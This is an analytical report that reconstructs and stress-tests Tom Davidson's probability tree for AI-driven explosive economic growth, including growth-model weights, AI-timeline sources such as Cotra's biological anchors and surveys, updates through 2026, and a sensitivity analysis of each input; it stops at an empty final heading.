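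He has this doubt because explosive growth in semi-endogenous models requires increasing returns to accumulable inputs. The recent period of steady growth had none, because labour was not accumulable. The models may therefore fit the modern data well but still be wrong about this mechanism, since it was not operating in the period those data cover.

### How good is the evidence for idea-based models?

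Idea-based models are attractive mainly because they explain both why growth accelerated for so long and why it stopped accelerating. They also allow for one-off changes around the Industrial Revolution, so a forecaster can accept them without believing that growth accelerated perfectly smoothly.

Many accumulation models can explain steady growth only if a parameter takes one exact value. In Frankel's model, output would reach infinity in a finite time if productivity rose slightly faster than capital per worker, and growth would fade to zero if productivity rose slightly slower. Davidson quotes the economist Robert Solow, who said one would have to "believe in the tooth fairy" to expect such luck. But Davidson finds the same problem in most idea-based models. Only the semi-endogenous ones largely avoid it, so this argument supports them more than it supports idea-based models in general.

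Growth accounting with modern data offers some support for the view that ideas drive growth more than machines do. It separates the growth that comes from more capital and more or better-educated workers from a remainder called total factor productivity. Davidson cites John Fernald and Charles Jones (2014), who attribute most growth to the remainder rather than to the accumulation of physical or human capital. They trace 58% of growth since 1950 to the rising share of people doing research, and 20% to education. But the remainder also includes better workflows and anything else that statisticians fail to measure, so its size alone does not show that deliberate research produced the growth.

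Testing whether more people produce more ideas requires societies that could not share ideas, such as Kremer's five isolated regions. Modern countries are unsuitable because they use each other's technology. Jones pointed out in 1997 that Belgium's growth does not come mainly from ideas invented by Belgians. Davidson concedes that other explanations may account for part of the match between the five regions' early populations and their later technology. Eurasia seems to have had a better supply of plants and animals suitable for domestication than Australia, and this alone may have delayed farming in Australia. Davidson also notes that Garfinkel, who doubts that growth accelerated smoothly, does not think new ideas were the main driver of growth before the Industrial Revolution.

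Even taken at face value, a link that took more than 11,000 years to appear is of little help in predicting how quickly technology would improve if AI multiplied the research workforce within a decade or two.

Davidson is partly convinced by the objection that nobody has confirmed the models that predict explosive growth. He writes that good evidence for or against any growth model is hard to get, and that empirical attempts to choose between models often give conflicting results. An 80% weight is high for a theory with such weak support. It makes more sense as a comparison with the accumulation models, because much of his case consists of faults in those models, and the third step allows for the possibility that both kinds are wrong.

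### Unanticipated bottlenecks

Davidson gives a 25% probability that something the models leave out will still hold growth back, and says he has done very little research on this. His examples include regulation of AI, the time it takes to extract and transport materials, slow physical experiments, and delays while people adjust to new technology.

His reasons for optimism are mostly comparisons. Large economies have grown by 10% a year, although only by catching up with richer ones. People already manage businesses that grow by 30% a year, and biological populations can grow even faster. He also expects strong incentives to remove any bottleneck, and argues that only one country would need to succeed.

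One country might be enough to raise world growth to 30%. If it produced 20% of GWP and grew by 40% a year while the rest of the world grew by 3%, world growth would reach 30% after about eight years (own calculation). The argument also works better for regulations, which a country can relax, than for unavoidable delays such as waiting for the harvest in a crop trial.

The 25% has less research behind it than the 80%. In the main text, Davidson says only that the probability of a bottleneck preventing 30% growth is below 50%. His comparisons show that 30% growth is not obviously impossible, which is compatible with a probability of 40% as well as 25%.

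### If the AI does not arrive

In the 55% of cases without a virtual worker by 2080, Davidson gives explosive growth a 2% chance. Part of this reflects the ignorance story, and part the possibility that other technologies might have similar effects to AI. Brain emulation, which would run human minds on computers, would let the workforce grow with output again. Radical biotechnology might make people more capable. He keeps the number low because the theories he favours attribute past acceleration to a growing population, and imply that growth could not accelerate again without a technology that increases the number or ability of minds. He calls the 2% less stable than his other probabilities and says 5–10% could be reasonable. At 2%, this branch adds about one percentage point to the total.

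The next question in the tree is whether growth will slow down, and here Davidson uses his 75% weight on semi-endogenous models. This weight is the probability that steady growth in income per person since about 1900 ultimately came from exponential population growth. Semi-endogenous models imply this, but so does Arrow's accumulation model, in which income per person grows only if the labour force does. The 75% is therefore not simply a part of the 80% on idea-based models.

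Davidson prefers this explanation because its main assumption, roughly exponential population growth, was true of the past century. Population growth slowed during the 20th century while income growth stayed fairly steady, but he considers this only weak evidence against the theory because other changes pushed growth up. A larger share of people went into research, education improved, and women and people of colour gained access to more jobs. But the share of people doing research cannot rise forever, so it cannot offset slower population growth indefinitely. Peter Kruse-Andersen (2017) used a semi-endogenous model to project that income per person would grow by an average of just 0.45% a year to 2100, even without allowing for slower population growth.

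Davidson still gives about a 25% chance that income per person in the richest countries will keep growing by about 2% a year to 2100. In a 2020 model by Pietro Peretto, growth stays steady without obviously requiring a parameter to have an exact value, because new firms keep spreading investment in technology more thinly. Davidson doubts this model, partly because it implies that firms multiply faster than people, whereas a few large companies dominate many industries. But he accepts that the model may be broadly right, or that some mechanism unknown to economists may keep growth steady.

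He first estimates a 75% chance that growth slows if the AI does not arrive. He assumes most other influences cancel out, then subtracts 10 points because less advanced AI might still raise growth somewhat. This leaves a 65% chance of a slowdown and a 35% chance that growth continues at about its recent rate.

A higher weight on semi-endogenous models would therefore shift probability from steady growth to slower growth, without directly changing the chance of an explosion. It would affect that chance indirectly, because the same models predict explosive growth if machines can replace workers, which supports the 80%, and make an explosion unlikely otherwise, which supports the 2%. Believing in these models makes the forecast depend heavily on AI, which accounts for 96% of the probability of explosive growth in the finished tree (own calculation).

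### The tree's other outcomes

Davidson defines four outcomes by growth in world income per person:

- Explosive growth is above 30% a year for more than ten years.
- A significant increase is above 5% for more than 20 years, without an explosion.
- Exponential growth averages between 1.5% and 5%.
- Sub-exponential growth averages less than 1.5%.

Two more forks are needed to work out their probabilities. If a bottleneck prevents explosive growth, Davidson gives an 80% chance that growth passes 5% first, because China's income per person has grown faster than that for decades and 5% is much closer to today's rate than 30%. He leaves 20% for a bottleneck below 5%, since the same obstacle may already be slowing the richest economies. He calls this split somewhat arbitrary. If the AI arrives but has no tendency to cause explosive growth, he gives exponential and sub-exponential growth 50% each.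 This is more optimistic than his 35% and 65% without the AI, because very advanced AI might at least help keep growth steady.

The table multiplies out the branches (own calculation). It counts a bottleneck below 5% as exponential growth.

| Outcome | Branches | Result | Davidson's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosive | 0.45 × 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.55 × 0.02 | 28.1% | About 30% |
| Significant increase | 0.45 × 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.8 | 7.2% | About 8% |
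| Exponential | 0.45 × 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.45 × 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.55 × 0.98 × 0.35 | 25.2% | About 25% |
| Sub-exponential | 0.45 × 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.55 × 0.98 × 0.65 | 39.5% | About 40% |

The results add up to 100%, but Davidson's figures add up to 103% because he rounds them. Rounding explains each figure except the 8%, since 7.2% would round to 7%. The most likely outcome in his forecast is that growth slows down.

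The four categories don't cover every possible outcome. For example, a six-year surge that raised output tenfold would be too short to count as either explosive growth or a significant increase, but it hardly fits steady growth either.

### At least 10%, about 30% and about 60%

The "at least 10%" in Davidson's blog post ("> 10%" in the report's conclusion) is the product of two lower bounds, 30% and one third. His central estimates in Appendix G are 45% and 60%, which multiply to 27%. The lower bounds are about 67% and 56% of the corresponding central estimates, but their product is only 37% of the central product (own calculation). He also gives both kinds of estimate for a slowdown, at least 25% in the blog post and about 40% as a central estimate.

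Davidson says that on another day his central figure might be as low as 15% or as high as 60%, but he considers it robust that the probability of explosive growth is above 10%. That lower bound was enough to answer Open Philanthropy's original question of whether economics gave good reason to dismiss the idea.

A note in the blog post puts the central estimate at around 25% and refers readers to Appendix G, where the figure is about 30%. The post came out eight days before the report, so Davidson may have revised the number. Or he may have meant only explosive growth caused by AI, which has a probability of 27% in the tree. Rounded to the nearest 5%, that is 25%, while the total of 28% becomes 30%.

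The 60% probability of explosive growth given AI robots is an 80% chance that AI would tend to cause explosive growth, multiplied by a 75% chance that no bottleneck prevents it. Davidson says that he would have picked about 75% if he had chosen the overall number directly, and that 60% may therefore be too low. An overall 75% is hard to reconcile with his two inputs. Changing only one of them to reach it would mean lowering the chance of a bottleneck from 25% to about 6%, or raising the chance of the tendency from 80% to 100% (own calculations).

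Breaking a forecast into steps can make it too low, because a little excess doubt at each step compounds. A direct guess can be too high if it overlooks a way to fail, and Davidson had hardly studied bottlenecks. That seems a good reason to keep the 60%, at least until someone has examined them properly. Using 75% instead would raise the headline probability from 28% to 35% (own calculation).

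## Where do the weights on the arrival of advanced AI come from?

Davidson's 45% probability that a virtual worker arrives by 2080 is also a weighted average, this time of forecasts about AI. He decides what probability each of three sources supports and how much weight to give it.

| Source | Weight | Davidson's reading for 2080 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ajeya Cotra's framework, which forecasts computing power | 0.70 | 50% | 35 points |
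| A survey of AI researchers | 0.15 | 45% | 6.75 points |
| His own report, which uses historical comparisons | 0.15 | 15% | 2.25 points |

The contributions add up to 44%, which Davidson rounds to 45%. His only explanation for the weights in Appendix G is that he trusts Cotra's framework most and the other two about equally.

Equal weights would lower the average to 37%, a fairly small change. His reading of Cotra's framework matters more. He lists low, best and high estimates from it of 40%, 70% and 90%. Replacing his 50% with these, and changing nothing else, would give averages of 37%, 58% and 72% (own calculations).

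The three sources also forecast different things. Cotra forecasts AI that transforms the economy. The survey respondents forecast machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. Davidson, in his own report, forecasts programs that do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human at no greater cost. He considers this closer than the survey's definition to what explosive growth would require. Averaging the three forecasts treats these milestones as interchangeable.

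### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra, a colleague of Davidson's at Open Philanthropy, asked in a 2020 draft report when a developer could afford the computation needed to train a transformative AI model. Epoch AI's 2023 review of AI timelines splits her method into an estimate of how much computation the training would take and an estimate of how much developers will be able to buy, given cheaper hardware, larger budgets and algorithms that get more out of each operation.

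Nobody knows how much computation it would take to train advanced AI, so Cotra used the human brain as a guide. There are several ways to count the computation that went into "training" a brain. They give very different answers, and she gave each method a weight.

| Anchor | What it counts | Median operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | About 10^28 | 5% |
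| Neural network (three versions) | Training a network that runs at about the brain's speed | Depends on the version | 65% |
| Genome | Training a network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | About 10^33 | 10% |
| Evolution | All the computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | About 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | Every anchor is too low | – | 10% |

The three neural network versions differ in their horizon, which is roughly how much data a model has to process before its performance can be judged. A short horizon might be a few seconds of experience, and a long one might be years. Training takes more computation with longer horizons. Cotra gave the medium horizon a weight of 30% and the short and long ones a combined 35%.

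Davidson therefore applies his weights on top of Cotra's. If he had accepted hers unchanged, the neural network anchors would have received 0.7 × 0.65, or about 46%, of the weight in his arrival estimate, and the evolution anchor 7% (own calculation). But he gives less weight to short horizons than she does, which he says is the main reason his estimate is below her best estimate of 70%. He also suspects that explosive growth needs more advanced AI than she assumes, perhaps including human-level robotics.

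According to *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, Cotra's estimates of the probability of transformative AI by 2036 ranged widely, from 2% (conservative) to 45% (aggressive), with a best estimate of 18%.

Davidson notes that Cotra defines "transformative AI" as AI that makes GWP grow by about 20–30% a year. Taken literally, her probability already includes something close to explosive growth, so multiplying it by the 60% chance that AI leads to explosive growth, as the tree does, would count the doubts about growth twice. In practice, her calculation stops at the date when someone can afford to train the model and does not work out the model's effect on the economy. It is therefore reasonable to treat her probability as a forecast of AI capability, as Davidson does, but a reader who takes the definition literally would need to raise the later probabilities in the tree.

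### The survey's two answers

In the 2016 survey, some AI researchers estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimated when "full automation of labour" would arrive, meaning that machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply. Davidson reads the first group's answers as a probability of about 60% by 2080. The second group's answers gave about 25% by 2075, which he extrapolates to 30% by 2080. The answers should have been similar, because machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation.

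He gets his 45% by giving the two answers equal weight, so it is a view that no researcher may have held. Using only the higher or the lower answer would move the node by only about two percentage points either way (own calculation). The gap between the answers is more worrying, because a small change of wording halved the probability, which suggests that the researchers' opinions were not firm.

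### A forecast that ignores progress in AI

Earlier in 2021, in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, Davidson tried to work out what someone should believe about when advanced AI will arrive before looking at the details of AI research. In Open Philanthropy's summary of the report, he imagines a person who has been isolated since the field began in 1956. Each year this person learns how many researchers the field had, how much computation it used, and that nobody has built AGI yet, but nothing else about what AI can do.

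He starts from Laplace's rule of succession, an old formula for estimating the chance of something from its record so far. A general version for a project that has failed every year is

P(success next year) = 1 / (1/q + n)

where n is the number of failed years and q is the chance of success in the first year. Laplace's rule sets q at one half. After 64 failures, from 1957 to 2020, the chance of success in 2021 would be 1 in 66, and the chance by 2036 would be 20%. But the same rule implies that the founders of the field should have expected to succeed within ten years with a probability of 91%, which is absurd for such an ambitious goal.

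Davidson therefore chose a much lower first-year chance by comparing AGI with four groups of other developments, known as reference classes. A first-year chance of about 1 in 300 reproduces his central estimates at this stage, 4% by 2036 and 18% by 2100 (own calculation).

| Reference class | AGI by 2036 | AGI by 2100 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious research field is pursuing | At least 1% | At least 7% | Most |
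| Technologies that transformed work and society | At most 9% | At most 33% | Some |
| Other exciting technologies now in development | At most 9% | At most 33% | Little |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | 6% | 25% | Least |

The first class sets a minimum probability. Research fields often reach very ambitious goals within decades, so Davidson thinks AGI deserved at least a 5% chance of arriving in the field's first 50 years. The second class sets a maximum, because he counts only two transformations of this size in 10,000 years, the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions. The summary describes the weights in words rather than numbers, and Davidson warns that other authors would have made different choices.

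He then adjusts for the size of the research effort. A typical field grows by about 4% a year, but he puts growth in the number of AI researchers at 11%, so each calendar year counts for more. That raises the estimate for 2036 from 4% to 8%. Measuring effort by computation raises it to 15%. His final figures, which average these approaches and give some weight to the possibility that AGI is impossible, are 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100, with a range of 5% to 35% for 2100. For 2080 he uses 15%, with low and high estimates of 4% and 30%.

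Davidson calls this a starting point, which a forecaster should then adjust after looking at AI itself. In the growth report, however, he averages it with forecasts that already use such evidence. A starting point doesn't really compete with the forecast that replaces it. One can defend the 0.15 weight as insurance in case the more detailed forecasts are badly wrong, but it lowers the result. Without the prior-based report, and with the other two weights scaled up to make up the difference, the 2080 probability would be 49% (own calculation).

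### Epoch AI's survey of its own staff

Epoch AI's 2023 review of ten forecasts of transformative AI or AGI uses the same kind of judgement, but openly and with more people. Eight staff members gave each forecast a subjective weight, and Epoch AI published all their answers along with a tool that lets readers substitute their own weights. The review separates five forecasts based on explicit models, which it compares to forming a prior, from five overall judgements by individuals or groups, which would already take such models into account.

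For the models, staff weighed how likely each one's assumptions were to be essentially right.

| Model | Average weight | Range among staff | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's biological anchors | 0.50 | 0.14–0.83 | 47% | 78% | 2052 |
| Davidson's prior-based report | 0.28 | 0.08–0.50 | 11% | 20% | After 2100 |
| Phase transitions | 0.16 | 0.04–0.29 | 8% | 21% | After 2100 |
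| Counting research insights | 0.03 | 0–0.15 | 8% | 15% | After 3000 |
| Whole brain emulation | 0.03 | 0–0.07 | 25% | 88% | 2064 |

(The individual answers actually average 0.52 for Cotra and 0.14 for phase transitions, which makes little difference.)

The phase transition model is based on Robin Hanson's idea that growth speeds up in occasional steps, and it estimates how many times the economy will double before the next step. If someone uses this model to estimate when AI will arrive, and then uses economic history again to judge whether AI would accelerate growth, they are partly counting the same evidence twice.

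Models based on the inputs to AI development give much earlier dates than models based on historical frequencies. Epoch AI's combined median for the five models is 2089. It comes from averaging Cotra's model, which predicts advanced AI by mid-century, with others that give it about a one in five chance by 2100. The average accurately reflects the staff's divided opinion, but hardly any of the models gives a date near 2089.

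The chance of arrival by 2100 depends heavily on who sets the weights. Staff at the same organisation weighted the same five models differently. Applying each person's weights to the probabilities in the table gives a chance of about 69% for the person who trusted Cotra's framework most and 33% for the person who trusted it least (own calculations).

The judgement-based forecasts agree more closely than the models do. Epoch AI staff gave a weight of 0.40 to Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with a strong record in competitions, 0.23 to the forecasting site Metaculus, 0.17 to Cotra's updated personal view, 0.12 to the view of Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, and 0.08 to a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts. The combined forecast has a median of 2045, with a 57% probability of advanced AI by 2050 and 88% by 2100. Its median is 44 years earlier than the combined median of the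 models. Epoch AI did not average the two groups.

Epoch AI took an ordinary weighted average of the models' probabilities, but for the judgements it took a geometric average of the odds, which gives more influence to confident forecasts. According to the review, the method of averaging can matter even more than the weights. For the models, though, it makes little difference at the dates in the table. Both methods give 51% by 2100, and by 2050 the ordinary average gives 29% and the geometric average 24% (own calculations; Epoch AI's smoothed curves give 54% by 2100 and 27% by 2050 with the ordinary average). By comparison, the two people at the extremes differ by 36 percentage points for 2100.

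### How the forecasts have moved since 2021

In 2022, Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI from about 2050 to 2040 and gave it a 60% chance of arriving by 2050. Her figures stop at 2050, but a curve that Epoch AI fitted to them reaches 90% by 2077. Davidson had earlier taken her best estimate to be 70% by 2080. Cotra revised her forecast partly because she had lowered her view of how capable AI would have to be to count as transformative, and partly because she had become more confident that larger versions of existing methods would be enough.

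Davidson extended Cotra's framework in 2023 by allowing AI to speed up AI research. According to Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), this moved the median date for AGI from 2053 to 2043. Simulations of the model with Davidson's own input ranges give an 89% chance that AI automates the whole economy before 2100.

Alexander then asks why even 2043 now looks late. He relies on a 2025 assessment by John Crox, who compared the assumptions in Davidson's model with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective computation (the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold a year. Their forecasts of spending and hardware prices were close, but they expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, and the actual figure was about 200%.

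If AGI needs 10^12 times the effective computation available in 2020, growth of 3.6-fold a year would reach that level in about 22 years, and growth of 10.7-fold in about 12 (own rough calculation). Crox reran Davidson's model with the new figures and got 2030 as the date for AGI. Cotra's original framework had given transformative AI an 8% chance of arriving by then.

Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 system halved every 16 months. She assumed progress would be slower for transformative AI. She wrote that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other. Alexander explains that algorithms improve faster on hard tasks, where there is more left to gain, than on easy ones such as the 2012 benchmark.

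The weights on the anchors mattered much less. Alexander reports that removing every anchor except the most plausible one, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the result, because the highest and lowest anchors cancel out. Davidson's doubts about short horizons have held up fairly well, since AI can already do most tasks that take people seconds without being AGI. Alexander considers the short-horizon anchor ruled out. Davidson's forecast was still inaccurate because the bigger error was in a growth rate that he and Cotra both used.

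Researchers' forecasts also moved earlier. In the 2022 AI Impacts survey, the median date for high-level machine intelligence was about 2060, almost the same as in 2016. A year later, in a survey of 2,778 researchers, it was 2047. When the question was worded as full automation, the median date was still more than 60 years later.

### Forecasts in 2025 and 2026

Alexander writes that by early 2026 most of the dates under discussion ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s. Later dates come mainly from people who expect current methods to fail. He says that AI systems were then doing tasks that take people hours, and were about to reach tasks that take a full day. By December 2026 the strongest models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

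That still falls short of a virtual worker, which would also have to handle months-long projects. But forecasters now only have to judge how much further the trend will go, whereas in 2021 they had to guess whether AI would ever handle long tasks.

Several recent forecasts concern milestones on the way to a virtual worker. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) predicts when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Daniel Kokotajlo's median for this moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the group's dates slightly earlier again. An automated programmer is narrower than a virtual worker, so these medians are best read as early dates for a virtual worker.

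Some people close to the subject don't accept the earliest dates. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, had predicted powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* puts the probability at about 6%. But rejecting a date in 2027 is no reason to expect one after 2080, the cutoff in Davidson's tree. Most of the current disagreement is about whether AI of this kind will arrive in a few years or a few decades, and both would be before that cutoff.

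### A present range for 2080

Davidson's 45% is now out of date, mainly because its largest input is outdated. He based 35 of the 44 points on a framework that contained an error making its dates too late, and its author has since moved her median date about ten years earlier.

His weights can still be used with newer inputs. The nearest available replacement for Cotra's figure is the 90% from Epoch AI's curve. Epoch AI puts the AI Impacts survey of 2022 at a 50% chance by 2059 and 74% by 2100, so a straight line between them gives about 62% by 2080. The figure from the prior-based report stays at 15%, because its method cannot include advances in AI capabilities since 2021. Apart from the growth in research effort, the only new input is a few more years without AGI. With the formula above and a first-year chance of 1 in 300, six more years without AGI lower the probability of AGI by 2080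 from 14% to 13% (own calculation).

The table shows the results (own calculations).

| Inputs, with Davidson's weights | Cotra | Survey | Prior-based report | Virtual worker by 2080 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's 2021 readings | 50% | 45% | 15% | 44% |
| Cotra's 2020 best estimate, others unchanged | 70% | 45% | 15% | 58% |
| Cotra's 2022 revision, as extended by Epoch AI, and the 2022 survey | 90% | 62% | 15% | 75% |
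| The same, without the prior-based report | 90% | 62% | – | 85% |

The 62% uses only the wording that produced earlier dates. Mixing in a 30% answer for full automation, as Davidson did, would lower the last two results by two or three percentage points. The 90% is less certain because it extends Cotra's forecast about 30 years past her last figure. Using 80% instead would make the last two results 68% and 77% (own calculations).

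Other forecasts fall near the top of this range, although their deadline is 20 years later. Epoch AI's combined judgements give 88% by 2100, Davidson's 2023 model gives 89%, and Besiroglu, in his debate with Clancy, gave about 80% for AI that matches human capacities this century. A range of 60% to 90% for a virtual worker by 2080 is therefore defensible, with 80% as a reasonable middle value. Most of the evidence since 2022 favours the upper half. But none of the most recent forecasts gives a probability for this exact milestone and date, and a median of 2030 or 2040 does not by itself determine the probability of arrival by 2080.

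Davidson included his doubt about robotics in his reading of Cotra. Anyone who uses the higher figures has to account for that doubt elsewhere. It fits better in the next step of the tree, which concerns how a virtual worker would affect growth.

The remaining disagreement about 2080 is mostly about whether current methods will lead to a virtual worker at all. Suppose the chance of arrival by 2080 is 95% if they do and 15% if they do not, the second figure coming from Davidson's prior-based report. An overall probability of 60% then requires a 56% chance that current methods succeed, 80% requires 81%, and 90% requires 94% (own calculations).

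## Which weights move the Open Philanthropy figure most?

Davidson allows that on another day his 30% might have been 15% or 60%. He treats as robust only the claim that explosive growth, steady growth and a slowdown each have a probability above 10%. He does not show which judgements would have to change to produce 15% or 60%, or how far they could change before one of the three probabilities fell to 10%, but his tree contains enough information to find out. The recalculated probabilities below are this report's own, made by changing some of his inputs and keeping the others fixed.

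In 2021 the date of advanced AI mattered far more than any view about economics. With the arrival forecasts of 2026, bottlenecks matter most.

### Four inputs and their effects

The probability of explosive growth in the tree is

P = v·t·(1 − b) + (1 − v)·a

where

- v is the probability that a virtual worker arrives by 2080 (0.45),
- t is the probability that such AI has a strong tendency to cause explosive growth (0.80),
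- b is the probability that an unanticipated bottleneck prevents it anyway (0.25),
- a is the probability of explosive growth if the AI does not arrive (0.02).

The partial derivative of P with respect to an input measures how fast the headline probability changes when only that input changes. At Davidson's values the derivatives are

- ∂P/∂v = t(1 − b) − a = 0.58
- ∂P/∂t = v(1 − b) ≈ 0.34
- ∂P/∂b = −v·t = −0.36
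- ∂P/∂a = 1 − v = 0.55

Raising the arrival probability by 10 percentage points adds 5.8 points to the headline probability. The same increase in the probability of the tendency adds 3.4 points, and the same increase in the probability of a bottleneck subtracts 3.6. Arrival has the largest effect because the tendency and the bottleneck matter only if the AI arrives, which has a 45% probability.

The derivative for growth without AI, 0.55, is almost as large, but this input has a narrow plausible range. Raising it to 10%, the highest value Davidson considers reasonable, adds only about 4 percentage points. A ranking of the inputs has to account for both the derivative and the plausible range of each.

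These effects are exact for a change of any size in one input, because P is linear in each input. They do not add up when several inputs change together. Alone, raising v to 0.95 adds 29 points and raising b to 0.60 subtracts 12.6. Adding both effects to 28.1% would give 44.5%, but the formula gives 30.5%, because a bottleneck lowers P more when AI is more likely to arrive.

### When the AI arrives

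With the other inputs unchanged, the formula reduces to

P = 0.02 + 0.58v

Davidson's sources gave him figures for 2080 ranging from 4% to 90%. Choosing among them moves the headline probability of explosive growth from 4% to 54%, with no change in assumptions about how economies grow. The low estimate in his own prior-based report, 4%, gives a headline probability of 4%, and that report's best estimate, 15%, gives 11%. His chosen 45% gives 28%. Cotra's best estimate of 70% gives 43%, and her high estimate of 90% gives 54%.

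Few people would rely entirely on the lowest or highest of these figures. A milder test keeps Davidson's weights on his three sources but uses the low reading of each: 40% for Cotra's framework, 30% for the survey of AI researchers and 4% for the prior-based report. The arrival probability is then 33% and the headline figure is 21%. With the high readings of 90%, 60% and 30%, the arrival probability is 77% and the headline figure is 46%.

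The weights on the sources again matter less than the probabilities taken from them. Moving 0.10 of weight from Cotra's framework to the prior-based report lowers the headline figure by 2 points, whereas using Cotra's best estimate instead of Davidson's 50% raises it by 8.

The 2080 deadline also has a small effect, because the arrival forecasts rise slowly that far out. Cotra's best estimate rises from 70% by 2080 to 80% by 2100, and the prior-based report's rises from 15% to 20%. If his other readings rose at a similar pace, a 2090 deadline would add two or three percentage points to the headline probability.

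Davidson's definition of the AI matters less than one might expect, because changing it moves v and t in opposite directions. He says that AI less capable than a virtual worker might be enough for explosive growth, and that a virtual worker might not be enough. Weaker AI would probably arrive sooner but be less likely to transform the economy. If a looser definition raised v from 0.45 to 0.55 and lowered t from 0.80 to 0.70, the headline figure would rise only from 28% to 30%. A forecaster who combines an optimistic arrival date for weak AI with Davidson's 80% for strong AI will get a number that is too high.

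### What a 15% or a 60% would take

Davidson could lower the headline probability to 15% by changing just one weight: lowering the arrival probability to 22%, lowering the tendency to 41%, or raising the chance of a bottleneck to 61%.

Reaching 60%, the upper end of Davidson's range, is much harder. If the probability that AI arrives by 2080 stays at 45%, even complete certainty that it would cause explosive growth gives only 46%, so different views about growth theory and bottlenecks are not enough. Changing the arrival forecast alone gives 60% only if AI is certain to arrive by 2080, because Davidson puts the chance of explosive growth at 60% if it does.

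The most natural way to reach 60% is to multiply his direct estimate of about 75% for explosive growth given AI by an 80% probability that AI arrives, which lies between Cotra's best and high estimates. The top of his range therefore seems to reflect days when he is more confident about both AI and growth.

If Davidson's doubts about the inputs rise and fall together, multiplying his average inputs also gives too low a central figure. Suppose, using invented numbers, that on half of all days he would give AI's arrival a 70% chance and explosive growth given AI an 80% chance, and on the other half 20% and 40%. These average to his actual 45% and 60%. But the headline would be 57% on the confident days and 10% on the doubtful ones, which average to 33% rather than 28%. Davidson does not report how his judgements vary, but this possibility is a reason not to treat 28% as the exact centre of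 his beliefs.

### The weight on idea-based models

Growth theory affects the headline through t. Davidson's steps from 0.80 to 0.90 and back to 0.80 give no rule for a reader who starts with a different weight on idea-based models. This formula is a reconstruction of them:

t ≈ (w + 0.5(1 − w)) × 0.8/0.9

Here w is the weight on idea-based models. The part in brackets uses the probabilities that his steps imply, which are 1 for idea-based models and one half for the others. The factor 0.8/0.9 is his final reduction to account for the chance that all the models fail.

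Moving all the weight from other models to idea-based models raises t from 0.44 to 0.89 and the headline probability from 16% to 31%. That is an increase of 15 percentage points, or 1.5 points for each 0.10 of weight. Dividing the weight equally between idea-based models and the rest gives 24%, which is hard to distinguish from Davidson's answer given how rough the inputs are.

The effect is small partly because AI arrives in fewer than half of all cases, and partly because the theories differ less on this outcome than on growth in general.

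The size of the effect depends on the reconstruction. Davidson's steps can also be read as adding 10 points and then subtracting 10, so that t equals w. The headline would then run from 1% to 35% as w goes from 0 to 1. But at w = 0, this reading would mean that AI workers never cause explosive growth in an accumulation model, and Davidson says that they do in many of those models. For weights between 0.5 and 1, the range is 24% to 31% with the reconstruction and 18% to 35% with the simpler reading. Both ranges are narrower than the range from the arrival forecasts.

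The final cut deserves more attention than the starting weight. Davidson writes that most of the 20% chance of no tendency comes from the possibility that no existing theory suits a world where machines can replace workers, rather than from any particular rival model. The reconstruction roughly matches this, since 11 of the 20 points come from a failure of all the models and 9 from the rivals. Doubling the chance of failure to 22% lowers the headline probability to 25%, and raising it to 50% lowers the headline probability to 16%, about the same as giving idea-based models no weight.

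Each percentage point of doubt about all the models lowers the forecast twice as much as a point of doubt about the idea-based ones. Davidson would change his forecast less if an economist persuaded him that accumulation models explain the past better than if one persuaded him that no growth model can be trusted so far from the conditions it was built for. Doubt about all the models would have a smaller effect for someone who, following the ignorance story, leaves some chance of explosive growth even if the models fail.

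### The semi-endogenous weight

Within the tree, Davidson's 75% weight on semi-endogenous models affects only the chance of a slowdown if the AI does not arrive.

Cutting the weight to 50% while keeping his 10-point deduction for possible help from weaker AI lowers the chance of a slowdown in that branch from 65% to 40%. In the forecast as a whole, the probability of slower growth falls from 40% to 26%, and the probability of steady growth rises from 25% to 39%. Steady growth replaces a slowdown as the most likely outcome, but the headline probability of explosive growth stays at 28%.

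A forecaster who changes how much they trust these models might still have to change the headline probability to stay consistent, because that trust also supports the 80% for t and the 2% for a. When Davidson's research raised his confidence in the semi-endogenous explanation of recent growth, he also put more weight on the possibility that AI would drive explosive growth.

The reverse should hold for someone who loses confidence in that explanation. Suppose they move 0.25 of weight out of the semi-endogenous models. If it all goes to other idea-based models, w stays at 0.80 and the headline figure stays at 28%. If it all goes to accumulation models, w falls to 0.55 and the headline figure falls to 24%.

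The same doubt should also raise *a* above 2%. If *a* is 5%, the 24% becomes 26%, so the full adjustment lowers the headline figure by a few percentage points at most.

### Bottlenecks

Raising the chance of a bottleneck from 10% to 60% lowers the headline probability from 34% to 16%. This 18-point drop is larger than the change from varying w between 0 and 1.

If this input were 50%, the upper limit in Davidson's main text, instead of his 25%, the headline probability would be 19%, a third lower. Of the inputs that substantially affect the result, this one has the least research behind it, so studying it further would probably have improved the forecast more than studying which growth theory is right.

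Two economists who disagree could also both publish the bottleneck figure of 16%. One might reject idea-based models completely but accept Davidson's other judgements. The other might accept all his views on growth theory but give bottlenecks a 60% chance. The first would need a new theory of growth to change his mind, and the second would need evidence about things like regulation and slow physical experiments.

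### How firm is the 10% floor?

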